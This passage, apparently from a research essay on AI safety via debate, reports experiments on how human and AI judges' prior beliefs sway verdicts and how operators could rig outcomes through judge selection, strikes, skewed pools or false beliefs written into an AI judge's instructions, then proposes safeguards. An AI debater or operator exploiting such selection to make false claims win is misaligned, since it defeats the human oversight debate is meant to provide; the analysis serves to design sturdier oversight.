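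*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* links beliefs to verdicts more directly. The researchers first asked people a general question, such as whether anyone has built reliable supersonic aircraft. The debate was about a narrower question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or gave up researching them. The researchers wrote each false answer to fit the false general belief, and told the debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, to argue in line with it.

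| 92 judges | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| True general belief | 62% | 70% |
| False general belief | 20% | 44% |

The debate helped most where judges most needed help, but it did not remove the effect of prior belief. The correlation between general belief and verdict fell from about 0.42 to 0.26. Including two other groups that also read a debate and voted before discussing it brings the total to 324 judges, and the gap after the debate stays at 26 points, with a margin of error of about ten points.

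An operator who wanted the false claim to win could therefore have raised its chance from 41% to 56% by choosing only judges who held the false general belief. This 15-point gain comes from a single yes/no question, and a forecast that also ranked people within each group could produce a larger one. But this design suits forecasting unusually well because the researchers made the claims follow from the beliefs.

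Majority voting widened the gap, as it does with jurors. The researchers sorted individual votes into 72 panels of three and took each panel's majority. Panels on which most members held the true belief were right 83% of the time, compared with 42% for other panels.

Both experiments used claims with a known answer, since otherwise nobody could count mistakes. On questions of value, there may be no mistake to correct, and a judge's starting view could matter more.

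An operator who writes an AI judge's instructions may not need to search a pool for a judge with a useful belief, because the instructions can supply one. In the supersonic-aircraft experiment, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the debates with either the true or the false general belief written into its instructions. After the debate, the version with the true belief was right 93% of the time, and the version with the false belief was right 8% of the time. Part of this gap may be obedience, because the model was instructed to answer from that point of view, though also to change its mind for strong enough reasons.

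### Rules for choosing judges

The simplest protection is to draw judges at random and allow no strikes. Neither debater can then gain by selecting judges, whatever it knows. However, someone with extreme views will occasionally decide alone. A majority vote among three randomly drawn judges reduces this problem, because the average leaning of three people varies 42% less than one person's, but it takes three times as much human time. The judges probably don't need to discuss the debate with each other. In the supersonic-aircraft experiment, people who discussed the debate in small groups were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% after it.

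A panel of judges gives no protection if one side picks its members. At r = 0.3, an operator who picks the three most promising of ten judges wins a majority vote about 69% of the time on an evenly divided question, at least as often as with one hand-picked judge.

Equal strikes are a way to keep extreme judges out without trusting an operator. If each debater strikes four of ten judges and both forecast equally well, neither gains on an evenly divided question. But strikes achieve little unless the forecasts are good. At r = 0.3, the leanings of the judges who might be seated vary only 4% less than before the strikes, and at r = 0.6, 16% less. Debaters also need information about the judges to decide whom to strike. They can use it to tailor their arguments, and a debater who knows more than its opponent gains an advantage, as the brokerage firms did. A neutral official who removes judges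 with a conflict of interest would keep out some of the extreme judges without giving the debaters any information about them.

If debaters don't know who the judges are, they can't select them and have much less to go on in tailoring arguments to them, though a judge who may question the debaters will still give some clues. They also can't object to a judge with a stake in the answer, so someone else has to check for that. Hiding identities doesn't protect against weaknesses common to most people. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on four of these: anchoring on an early figure, trusting jargon, overlooking fallacies and preferring longer arguments.

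Withholding judges' records is a milder rule, but it works only if nobody can compile their own. A laboratory that runs thousands of debates already has the verdicts and an outside critic does not, so the laboratory would have the kind of advantage that firms have over customers in arbitration. Records are also needed to detect judges who always favour the same kind of answer, and to give more weight to people who judge well, as Irving and colleagues suggested. An auditor could keep the records for these purposes and show them to neither side.

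Using fresh judges keeps records short. If ρ is 0.1, cutting each judge's record from ten verdicts to one reduces the gain from picking the best of ten judges from about 17 percentage points to about 8. But it requires recruiting more judges, and they will be less experienced. The COVID-19 experiment got its 448 debate verdicts from no more than 68 people, and with a new judge for each debate it would have needed 448 people. Fresh judges also don't protect against an operator who interviews them first, because forecasts from a long interview can match or beat those from a record.

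None of these rules controls who enters the judge pool. Suppose an operator recruits a pool in which 70% of people hold the false general belief instead of 50%, then draws judges from it at random. Based on the figures from the supersonic-aircraft experiment, a debater defending the false claim would win about 48% of the time with a single judge, compared with 43% for the balanced pool. With a panel of three, its chance would rise from about 38% to 49%. A panel is therefore safer than a single judge when the pool is balanced, but not when it is skewed this way. Publishing the pool's overall answers to a few relevant questions would let outsiders notice the imbalance without identifying any judge.
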